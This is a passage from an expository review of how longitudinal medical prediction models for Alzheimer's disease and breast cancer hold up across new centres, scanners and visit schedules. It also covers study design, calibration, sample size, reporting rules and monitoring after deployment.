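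AD Course Map, which Koval, Bône and colleagues (2021), in *AD Course Map charts Alzheimer's disease progression*, introduced, takes a different approach. It assumes that every measurement follows an S-shaped curve from normal to severely abnormal. In simplified form,

severity = 1/(1 + e^(−rα(age − m)))

where r is the typical speed for that measurement, α is the patient's speed relative to the average, and m is the age at which the patient is halfway along the curve. With r = 0.25, α = 1.5 and m = 76, severity is 0.50 at 76 and 0.82 at 80. The model estimates each patient's speed and timing from past visits and can then give a value at any age. It needs no time steps, and gaps between visits require no filling.

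A diagnosis is a category and does not fit a smooth curve, so Zhang and colleagues converted the model's predicted Clinical Dementia Rating into probabilities. For example, a rating of 0.1 became an 80% chance of being cognitively normal and a 20% chance of mild impairment.

### Predicting diagnosis

The table shows the mAUC for diagnosis, averaged over 20 versions of each model trained on different parts of ADNI.

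| Model | ADNI | AIBL | MACC | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2C-FNN | 0.946 | 0.911 | 0.958 | 0.794 |
| L2C-XGBnw | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.746 |
| L2C-XGBw (Frog) | 0.942 | 0.889 | 0.960 | 0.702 |
| MinimalRNN | 0.916 | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.739 |
| AD Course Map | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.835 | 0.743 |

The three L2C models scored almost the same within ADNI, with a gap of 0.004 between the best and the worst. In OASIS-3 the gap was 0.092, so tests within ADNI were not useful for choosing between them. AD Course Map's score fell the least in OASIS-3 (by 0.104), but mainly because it was the lowest to begin with.

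Frog's loss of 0.240 was the largest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its separate models for different horizons suited ADNI's schedule better than those of other cohorts, and that splitting the training data left each model with fewer examples. Dropping the horizon ranges raised the mAUC in OASIS-3 by 0.044, and replacing the trees with one network raised it by another 0.048. Zhang and colleagues attribute the second gain to learning the three outcomes together, but switching from trees to a neural network could also explain it.

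The L2C models did slightly better in the Singapore memory clinics (MACC) than in ADNI. But MACC participants varied much more in how ill they were, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points on the MMSE at the first visit compared with 2.6 in ADNI, and it is easier to rank people correctly when some are severely impaired and others are well. This could have hidden a real loss in performance from the new scanners or the less frequent visits.

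OASIS-3 may have been harder for the opposite reason. Only 27 of its participants had a diagnosis of mild impairment at the first visit, yet a third of the mAUC depends on separating mild impairment from the other two diagnoses. Participants were also followed for much longer, so models had to predict further ahead. Missing MRI scans are an unlikely cause, because L2C-FNN predicted diagnosis about as accurately when Zhang and colleagues hid all of the MRI measurements from it. Hiding past diagnoses reduced accuracy by 3–10%.

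For the same reason, these results provide little information about scanner effects. A new scanner can change a person's measured brain volumes without much effect on a prediction that hardly depends on them.

### Predicting ventricular volume and cognition

Ventricular volume is a better test of imaging measurements, because hiding the MRI data made predictions of ventricular volume several times worse. The table shows L2C-FNN's average errors.

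| | ADNI | AIBL | MACC | OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE (points) | 1.82 | 1.31 | 2.70 | 1.53 |
| Ventricles (% of the space inside the skull) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The error for the ventricles more than doubled in OASIS-3. Zhang and colleagues point out that 72% of visits there had no MRI, so the models often had few or no earlier volumes to use. Their experiment with hidden data supports this explanation. Among people with at least one earlier MRI measurement, the error in OASIS-3 was 0.20%, almost the same as in ADNI. When the team hid these people's MRI data, the error rose to 1.03%.

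Mixing people with and without MRI could therefore account for the whole increase. If 26% of participants had no earlier MRI and an error of 1.03%, and the rest had an error of 0.20%, the average would be 0.41%. Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing this smaller group directly with the full cohort, and its members may have been easier to predict for other reasons. Even so, the result suggests that the lack of scans increased the error more than the change of scanner did. A small scanner offset would also be hard to detect here because ventricle size varies greatly between people.

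The MMSE results show why errors from different cohorts are hard to compare. L2C-FNN had a smaller error in AIBL and OASIS-3 than in ADNI, probably because most people in those two cohorts scored near the maximum and had little room to change. The error was much larger in MACC, where the average score was almost six points lower than in ADNI.

Ranking models within each cohort avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models on each task in each outside cohort, with ties when differences were not statistically significant. They summed the ranks over the three cohorts, so the best possible score is 3 per task and 9 overall.

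| Model | MMSE | Ventricles | Diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2C-FNN | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| L2C-XGBnw | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| AD Course Map | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| MinimalRNN | 7 | 12 | 6 | 25 |
| L2C-XGBw (Frog) | 9 | 11 | 7 | 27 |

Frog, which had won TADPOLE on ADNI data, came last. AD Course Map tied for first on the MMSE and came last on diagnosis, so the best choice of model depends on what a clinic wants to predict. The ranks do not show how large the differences were, and some were small.

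### Fewer visits and longer horizons

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of visits the models received while keeping the people the same. They used one to four visits in OASIS-3, one to three in MACC, and one or two in AIBL. Accuracy generally improved with more visits. L2C-FNN matched or beat every other model in all but two comparisons, both of which involved predicting ventricular volume from a single visit. In those, AD Course Map did better in MACC and L2C-XGBnw did better in OASIS-3.

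This design separates the effect of a shorter history from that of a new cohort, but only for people who attended often. An OASIS-3 participant needed about eight visits to supply four as input, because the second half was used for testing. People who dropped out early, perhaps because they were getting worse, were not part of the comparison.

Predictions became less accurate further into the future, up to the limit of six years. L2C-FNN again matched or beat the others, except that AD Course Map predicted the MMSE better in MACC during the first two years. L2C-FNN's lead over MinimalRNN grew with the horizon, as expected if errors build up over MinimalRNN's monthly steps. The main results give more weight to short horizons because people with a five-year follow-up usually have earlier visits too, while many with a one-year follow-up never return.

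Neither analysis shows how much of the total loss came from the schedule, because the patients and scanners changed along with it.

### Separating cohort from schedule statistically

Maheux, Koval and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting individual progression trajectories in Alzheimer's disease*, came closer to separating these effects. They trained AD Course Map and the recurrent network of Nguyen and colleagues on 866 ADNI participants whose brains contained amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. They then tested both models on other ADNI participants and on four cohorts from Australia, Japan and Europe. The average time between visits ranged from 6 months in PharmaCog, a European study, to 18 months in AIBL.

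The team used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor changed the error, with the other factors held constant. The forecasts were of scores on ADAS-Cog13, a cognitive test scored from 0 to 85. For a typical participant and a three-year forecast, AD Course Map's average error was 5.98 points and the recurrent network's was 6.53. The table shows how each factor changed AD Course Map's error.

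| Change | Effect on error (points) |
|---|---|
| One more year ahead | +0.80 |
| One, two or three past visits | No significant difference |
| No MRI data | +0.27 |
| No amyloid scan | +0.54 |
| Japanese cohort instead of ADNI | about −0.6 |
| PharmaCog instead of ADNI | about −1.1 |

The prediction horizon clearly mattered, while the number of past visits did not. Moving to another cohort reduced the error, so new centres do not always make a model worse. Missing MRI data had a small effect, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that hiding MRI raised the error for the MMSE by only 2–6%.

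These estimates compare ADNI with only two other cohorts, because AIBL and the French MEMENTO cohort do not have ADAS-Cog13 scores. All of the cohorts followed ADNI's MRI protocol, so they test robustness much less severely than data from ordinary hospitals would. The cohort effect still combines differences in patients, scanners and local testing practice. For example, PharmaCog enrolled only people with mild impairment.

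### From a three-year forecast to the next visit

*Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test in which the prediction target changed along with the cohort. The researchers trained a network on 2,649 people from ADNI, OASIS-2 and MIRIAD, a smaller study of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls. The network combines clinical data with brain MRI and uses a differential equation to update its summary of the patient between visits. One of its tasks was to predict whether a person would progress to a more advanced stage within three years.

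The team took unusual care to prevent leakage. They deleted each sampled person's later visits and confirmed that the model's inputs and outputs for earlier visits did not change. Because OASIS-3 includes people from OASIS-2, the team also excluded 135 OASIS-3 participants whose sex, education, handedness, age and head size suggested that they might be in the training data.

In OASIS-3, the team tested whether the network could predict progression by a person's next recorded visit, whenever that was, instead of within three years. Its AUC was 0.733, compared with 0.884 for people with mild impairment in the original cohorts. The difference of 0.151 does not measure only the loss at a new centre, because the outcome being predicted also changed.

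The new target can reverse the correct ranking of two patients. Suppose one woman has a 10% risk of progressing each year and another has a 5% risk. Over three years their risks are 27% and 14%, so a good model ranks the first woman higher. But if the first woman returns after one year and the second after three, their risks of progressing by the next visit are 10% and 14%, so the second woman should now rank higher, although neither woman's disease has changed. The network was not given the time of the next visit, so it could not allow for this.

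A simpler model did better than the network on the new target. It combined logistic regression with decision trees, used only tabular data such as clinical measurements, and had an AUC of 0.768. Averaging the two models' rankings gave 0.764, and logistic regression alone gave 0.710. The test included only 707 visits and the team did not calculate confidence intervals for these differences, so the tabular model's lead of 0.035 over the network could be due to chance. However, the tabular model also did better in the original cohorts.

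Replacing the differential equation with an ordinary recurrent network that receives the time between visits made no detectable difference either. That comparison used only the original cohorts, so it doesn't show which version would perform better under a new visit schedule.

Calibration for progression in OASIS-3 was poor. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates, was 0.401. A correction based on the original cohorts reduced it to 0.303, or about 30 percentage points. Some of this error is expected, because a three-year risk was used for visits that may be only a year away. But the shorter horizon is probably not the only cause. In the training data, 27% of eligible visits were followed by progression within three years, so a model that predicted an average risk of 27% would be off by only 27 points even if nobody progressed.

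For diagnosis, which does not depend on the prediction horizon, the same correction reduced the calibration error from 0.197 to 0.052. The AUC for diagnosis still fell from 0.935 in the original cohorts to 0.763 in OASIS-3. The original figure mostly reflects performance in ADNI, which supplied 88% of the visits. The AUC was 0.947 in ADNI, 0.629 in OASIS-2 and 0.424 in MIRIAD, even though the network had trained on people from all three.

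One likely reason is that the cohorts supply different inputs. The team withheld cognitive scores from the network when it predicted diagnosis, to avoid circular predictions. ADNI has many other useful measurements, such as regional brain volumes and proteins in the spinal fluid, but OASIS-2 and MIRIAD have few. Only 219 people in the training data had usable MRI images, and none of them came from ADNI. In OASIS-3, every visit had an image. The available data therefore changed along with the scanners, patients and schedule.

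### Earlier mammograms in British Columbia

In *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, Jiang, Bennett and Colditz (2025) report a more successful transfer, with a model that does take images as input. They developed it on mammograms taken outside any organised programme in St. Louis and tested it on 206,929 women in British Columbia, where a provincial programme offers a mammogram every two years. During follow-up, 4,168 of the women developed breast cancer. The analysis excluded cancers found within six months of the mammogram.

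The model can use a single mammogram or a series. Its AUC for predicting cancer within five years rose as it received more of each woman's history.

| Images used | Mean number of mammograms | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Current mammogram | 1.0 | 0.71 (0.69–0.72) |
| Plus the previous 2 years | 1.4 | 0.75 (0.73–0.77) |
| Plus the previous 4 years | 1.8 | 0.78 (0.77–0.80) |

The model's AUC was 0.81 in an earlier external test, so its performance dropped only slightly in Canada. Earlier images improved it by 0.07, compared with 0.003 for LongiMam, but LongiMam's task was easier, which left less room for earlier images to help.

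The gain is also surprisingly large given that women had fewer than two mammograms on average. The timing of visits may have contributed. A quarter of the women who developed cancer had gaps of 1.1 years or less between mammograms, while a quarter of the other women had gaps of 1.5 years or less. The women who developed cancer were also more likely to have a family history of breast cancer (26% compared with 16%), which may be why some came more often. A model that receives the dates could use short gaps as a sign of higher risk. Testing it with the images but without the dates would show whether this happened.

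After Jiang and colleagues adjusted the model's risks to match American cancer rates, it was well calibrated in British Columbia, where predicted and observed risks agreed across all ten risk groups. The prediction horizon stayed at five years when the model was applied to the new data, whereas it changed in the OASIS-3 test.

Accuracy was also similar across ethnic groups, with an AUC of 0.80 for White women, 0.77 for East Asian and Indigenous women, and 0.75 for South Asian women. None of these differences was statistically significant, although only 39 Indigenous women and 122 South Asian women had cancer. The evidence on scanners is weaker because 95% of the programme's mammograms came from Hologic machines, and Jiang and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the 5% from GE machines.

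## How should a study test for both kinds of shift?

Mussa and colleagues reviewed 102 longitudinal studies, and only 24% included external validation. Those tests did not necessarily involve a different follow-up schedule.

### Selective publication

The longitudinal model did better than a single-scan version in all of the review's roughly 49 comparisons. Selective publication could produce this record. Suppose that earlier scans really raise the AUC by 0.02, and that chance adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each measured gain. The single-scan model would then do better in about a quarter of comparisons, or 12 of 49. If researchers published only the other three quarters, the longitudinal model would do better in every published comparison, and the average published gain would be 0.033. Even if earlier scans didn't help at all, the published gains would average 0.024.

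Gains are reported inconsistently, so it is impossible to say how large this effect is in practice. The review also left out preprints and conference abstracts, where unfavourable results may be easier to find. Two models described earlier had unfavourable results. The lung cancer model of Li and colleagues did slightly worse with earlier scans than without them, and earlier mammograms added almost nothing to LongiMam's accuracy.

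Researchers can also produce one-sided results before they submit anything, by tuning the new model until it beats a baseline that they leave untuned. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) describe a related temptation to re-analyse data until the AUC passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, because many people call values above these thresholds "good" or "excellent".

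*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The study estimated that 86% of the classification papers had more than a 5% chance of making a false claim, and 58% had more than a 30% chance. These estimates depend on how often two models get the same images right, which papers rarely report, but the conclusion held under a range of assumptions.

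Prediction models in surgery show a similar pattern. In *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery* (2026), the four models with an AUC above 0.90 all came from single-centre studies of 82 to 539 patients. The models from two larger studies, with 6,236 and 30,926 patients, had AUCs of 0.68 and 0.71. Overfitting in small samples and selective publication could explain this equally well. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026) found few low AUCs among published models and concluded that publication bias was likely. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because AUCs close to 1 have smaller standard errors, which can distort the test for publication bias even if no study is missing.

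Mussa and colleagues call for public challenges with standard longitudinal datasets. If the organisers reported every entry, teams could not withhold poor results, which would help reduce selective publication.

### The steps of a test

A study can test for both kinds of shift if its cohort includes several centres and irregular visits. The table lists the steps and the problem each one can detect.

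| Step | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Keep all of a patient's scans on one side of the split | A model that recognises patients rather than disease |
| Hold out whole centres | The combined loss from new scanners, patients and labelling habits |
| Remove visits at random | Dependence on a long history |
| Remove visits according to illness | Use of visit numbers and dates as a clue to illness |
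| Report accuracy by centre and interval | Losses that appear only when both change |
| Compare with a single-scan model and a dates-only model | Gains that do not come from change between images |
| Check calibration at each prediction horizon | Risks that are right for one period and wrong for another |

### Splitting by patient and by centre

In their glioblastoma study, Guo and colleagues kept every scan and every pair of scans from a patient in the same test group. A patient with five scans supplies ten possible pairs. If a study instead assigned 80% of all pairs to training at random, then for almost every test pair from this patient, the training set would include another pair from the same patient. The network could then do well by recognising the patient's anatomy.

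The split also has to come before any step that learns from the data, including harmonisation. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026) warns that choosing features on the full dataset makes results look too good. Studies need a separate check for information leaking from future visits. For example, Otapo and colleagues tested for this by deleting later visits.

To test how a model handles a change of centre, researchers can leave out each centre in turn, train on the rest and test on the one they left out. The training data should exclude patients who were also scanned at the held-out centre. Accuracy may drop partly because the held-out centre's scans are harder to interpret, so it helps to train a second model with some of that centre's patients added to the training data, then test both models on the centre's remaining patients. The difference in accuracy shows how much the first model lost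 by training without that centre's data.

*Radiomics in Medical Imaging* also describes temporal validation, in which researchers train a model on earlier cases and test it on later ones. This can reveal the effect of a scanner upgrade at a centre already represented in the training data. According to the review, both external and temporal validation remain uncommon.

### Removing visits on purpose

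Few cohort studies assign follow-up schedules at random, but researchers can simulate a sparser schedule by removing some of the earlier scans from a trained model's input. They should keep the latest scan and the outcome so that the prediction horizon does not change.

Removing scans at random tests whether the model can work with a shorter history, while removing them according to illness tests whether it uses the number of visits to make its prediction. The table shows both ways of removing scans in a hypothetical study where people who later develop dementia have an average of six earlier scans and people who stay healthy have three.

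| Version of the test data | Earlier scans, later dementia | Earlier scans, healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 |
| Half of everyone's scans hidden | 3 | 1.5 |
| Half hidden only in people who develop dementia | 3 | 3 |

The last version contains more scans than the one before it, so a model that relies only on the images should do at least as well on it. If the model does worse, it was probably using the difference in visit numbers, which the last version removes.

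Researchers can also simulate patients who miss visits because they are too ill. They hide a scan if the scan itself shows marked decline, for example if the hippocampus has shrunk sharply since the previous visit. The hidden visits are then missing not at random. A model that has learned to treat a missed visit as a sign of good health would underestimate these patients' risk.

The choice of which scans to hide can distort a comparison. *CRONOS* reports that when its developers drew a new random selection for each round of validation, even a trivial baseline's score changed sharply between rounds, which made picking the best version of a model arbitrary. They therefore used one fixed selection for every model. For a final test, using several fixed selections would also show how much the result depends on the draw.

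Hiding scans can lengthen the gaps between them, for example from six months to a year, but cannot shorten them. To test a model on a denser schedule than the one it was trained on, a study needs at least some patients with frequent scans.

### Accuracy by centre and interval

A study that tests a new centre and a new interval separately can miss a drop in performance that occurs only when both change. The table gives invented AUCs for a model trained on scans taken a year apart.

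| | Scans 12 months apart | Scans 3 months apart |
|---|---|---|
| Training centres | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Held-out centre | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The new centre alone lowers the AUC by 0.04, and the new interval alone lowers it by 0.03. If the two losses added up, the AUC in the last cell would be 0.77, but it is 0.70. A scanner offset could cause this extra loss of 0.07, since it distorts the yearly rate more over a short interval. If so, the loss should be concentrated in patients who changed scanner between their two scans, and the study can check this by reporting their results separately.

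Both columns should contain the same patients where possible. For example, the model could compare each patient's latest scan with one from 3 months earlier and with one from 12 months earlier. The rows will still contain different patients, so the difference between rows combines the effects of patients and scanners.

An overall AUC can hide differences between cohorts, as it did for Otapo and colleagues' network, which did no better than guessing in one of its three training cohorts.

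### A model that sees only the dates

A dates-only baseline predicts the outcome from the number of visits and the gaps between them, without images, measurements or diagnoses. A logistic regression is enough. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the schedule contains little information about the outcome.

A high baseline score shows that the clue exists, but not that the full model uses it. The thinning test gives better evidence of whether it does. The baseline is still worth running because it takes almost no effort and can change how one interprets a result. A baseline would have helped explain why scan dates improved TREX, the rectal cancer model.

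The single-scan baseline is useful only if it has the same image network, the same training patients and as much tuning as the longitudinal model. The same applies to a version that receives several scans without their dates.

### Calibration at each horizon

A model that predicts risk over one, three and five years needs a separate calibration check for each period, and ideally for each centre. Patients who leave the study early complicate these checks. Otapo and colleagues labelled a visit positive if the person progressed within three years, and negative only if they had nearly three years of follow-up without progressing. They labelled visits with shorter follow-up and no progression as unknown.

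Labels of this kind can make the observed risk look too high. Suppose that 100 patients have a three-year risk of 30%, with ten due to progress each year. After the first year, 40% of those who are still well leave for reasons unrelated to their health. Ten patients have already progressed, and 12 of the other 20 who are due to progress do so while still in the study. Another 42 stay for three years without progressing. The observed risk among patients with known outcomes is then 22 out of 64, or 34%, so a perfectly calibrated model would seem to underestimate the risk.

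The Kaplan–Meier method avoids this by calculating each year's risk among the people still in the study, which gives the correct 30%. It assumes that people who leave have the same risk as those who stay. If sicker patients drop out more often, it underestimates the risk.

Researchers also need fresh data to judge a correction to a model's probabilities. Otapo and colleagues fitted their correction for diagnosis on the same internal predictions they used to measure the remaining error, which was about 0.03. The remaining error was larger in OASIS-3, which they did not use for fitting.

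### How many cases does the test need?

The number of people with the disease usually limits how much a study can learn from such a test. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUC of A:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₁n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of cases, n₀ is the number of controls (people without the disease), Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The table shows the results for an AUC of 0.75.

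| Cases | Controls | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

Having ten times as many controls barely makes an AUC more precise if the number of cases stays the same. This is a serious problem for a table of results by centre and interval, because each cell contains only a fraction of the cases. With 20 cases per cell and different patients in each, a difference between two cells' AUCs would have to be about 0.18 to be statistically significant. If the two AUCs come from the same patients and have a correlation of 0.8, a difference of about 0.08 is enough.

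Testing whether centre and interval interact is harder still, because the calculation combines the sampling errors of four cells. In the example above, the extra loss of 0.07 would not be statistically significant even with 200 cases in each cell, unless the columns shared patients. A study with fewer cases can use broader interval groups or fit one statistical model to all the data, as Maheux and colleagues did for dementia forecasts. It should still report how many cases each cell contains.

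The number of centres matters too. Suppose a model's AUC averages 0.75 over five held-out centres, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between them. A standard 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a sixth centre runs from 0.63 to 0.87, however many patients the first five had.

Published comparisons are often too small to answer even simpler questions. In the classification papers that Christodoulou and colleagues examined, the median gain in accuracy was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images. Their simulations suggest that showing such a gain convincingly requires at least eight times as many images.

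### Balanced splits

In a small cohort, a random split can put most of the unusual patients in the test set. To prevent this, Liu, Ottesen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Partitioning*, describe each patient with six numbers: the lowest, highest and average brightness of the first scan, the spread of its brightness, the length of follow-up and the number of scans. An algorithm groups similar patients into clusters, and the training, validation and test sets each receive a proportionate share of every cluster.

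The team tried this on brain MRI from 149 patients at one centre. With a random split, the patients' peak brightness averaged 1.40 in the training set and 1.88 in the validation set. Balancing reduced the largest such gap from 34.1% to under 2.1%.

The balanced split did not improve the timing in the same example. The average time since the first scan differed between the three sets by up to 0.94 hours with the random split and 0.99 hours with the balanced one. When the team repeated the process with ten random seeds, balanced splits typically kept this average within half an hour of the cohort's, while some random splits were off by more than 4.5 hours. Follow-up lasted only 48 hours, so the experiment provides little evidence about cohorts followed over several years.

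Liu and colleagues did not train a prediction model, so they have not shown a gain in accuracy. They describe the benefit for later evaluation as an open question. Balancing also removes the difference between training and test data that a robustness test needs. It may help developers compare designs within the training centres, where chance differences between small groups can interfere with the comparison. A held-out centre, however, should keep its own mix of patients and follow-up intervals.

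### What reporting rules and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) set it out in *TRIPOD+AI statement*. Several items concern centres and follow-up:

- the number and location of centres
- the dates of recruitment and the end of follow-up
- the prediction horizon, and how and when the researchers measured each predictor
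- the follow-up time and the amount of missing data in each data source
- differences between the development and test data
- the reasons for the sample size

The checklist also includes an item on how researchers dealt with variation in performance between hospitals, but they need to report results for this only if they examined it. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains TRIPOD-Cluster, a separate 19-item checklist for studies that combine data from several hospitals or cohorts.

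A study could satisfy TRIPOD+AI without reporting accuracy by follow-up interval or the reason for each visit. Collins and colleagues intend it as a minimum standard for reporting, not a guide to designing a test. They also ask for a protocol and a registration number, which could help counter selective publication because readers can see which comparisons the researchers had planned.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI products. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends evaluating performance across subgroups and using representative data for development, testing and monitoring. The section on bias lists age, sex, healthcare setting and input device as examples of how subgroups can differ, but not visit schedule. The guidance also asks companies to list compatible input devices and image acquisition protocols.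 For a longitudinal model, it would make sense to add the range of intervals and the number of earlier scans that the company has tested.

These recommendations are not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the document is one of the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

### Monitoring after deployment

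The FDA draft warns of data drift, a gradual change in a model's inputs that users may not notice. A hospital can monitor many inputs without waiting for patients' outcomes. For a longitudinal model, these include the scanner and its software version, the interval between scans, the number of earlier scans and the share of patients who changed scanner. The hospital should also track how often the model fails to return a score.

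A hospital can detect a shift early from the scores alone. Suppose it screens 500 women a month with a cut-off meant to flag 14% of them, or about 70. Chance alone would rarely take the number below 55 or above 85. If the hospital flagged 29%, as happened in the American study cited earlier, that would be 145 women, and staff could spot the problem within a month.

Accuracy takes much longer to measure because, as with fine-tuning, the hospital has to wait for the outcomes. At the British five-year cancer rate, the 6,000 women from one year would include about 66 cases. An AUC of 0.75 would then have a confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.82.

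Using the model can also change the data it later receives. If doctors recall high-risk patients sooner, short intervals between scans become more common among those patients, and doctors may find their disease earlier. A later drop in accuracy could then come from the new recall policy rather than the scanner. Scanning a random sample of patients on a fixed schedule, whatever their scores, would help separate these two causes, provided that no high-risk patient waits longer as a result.
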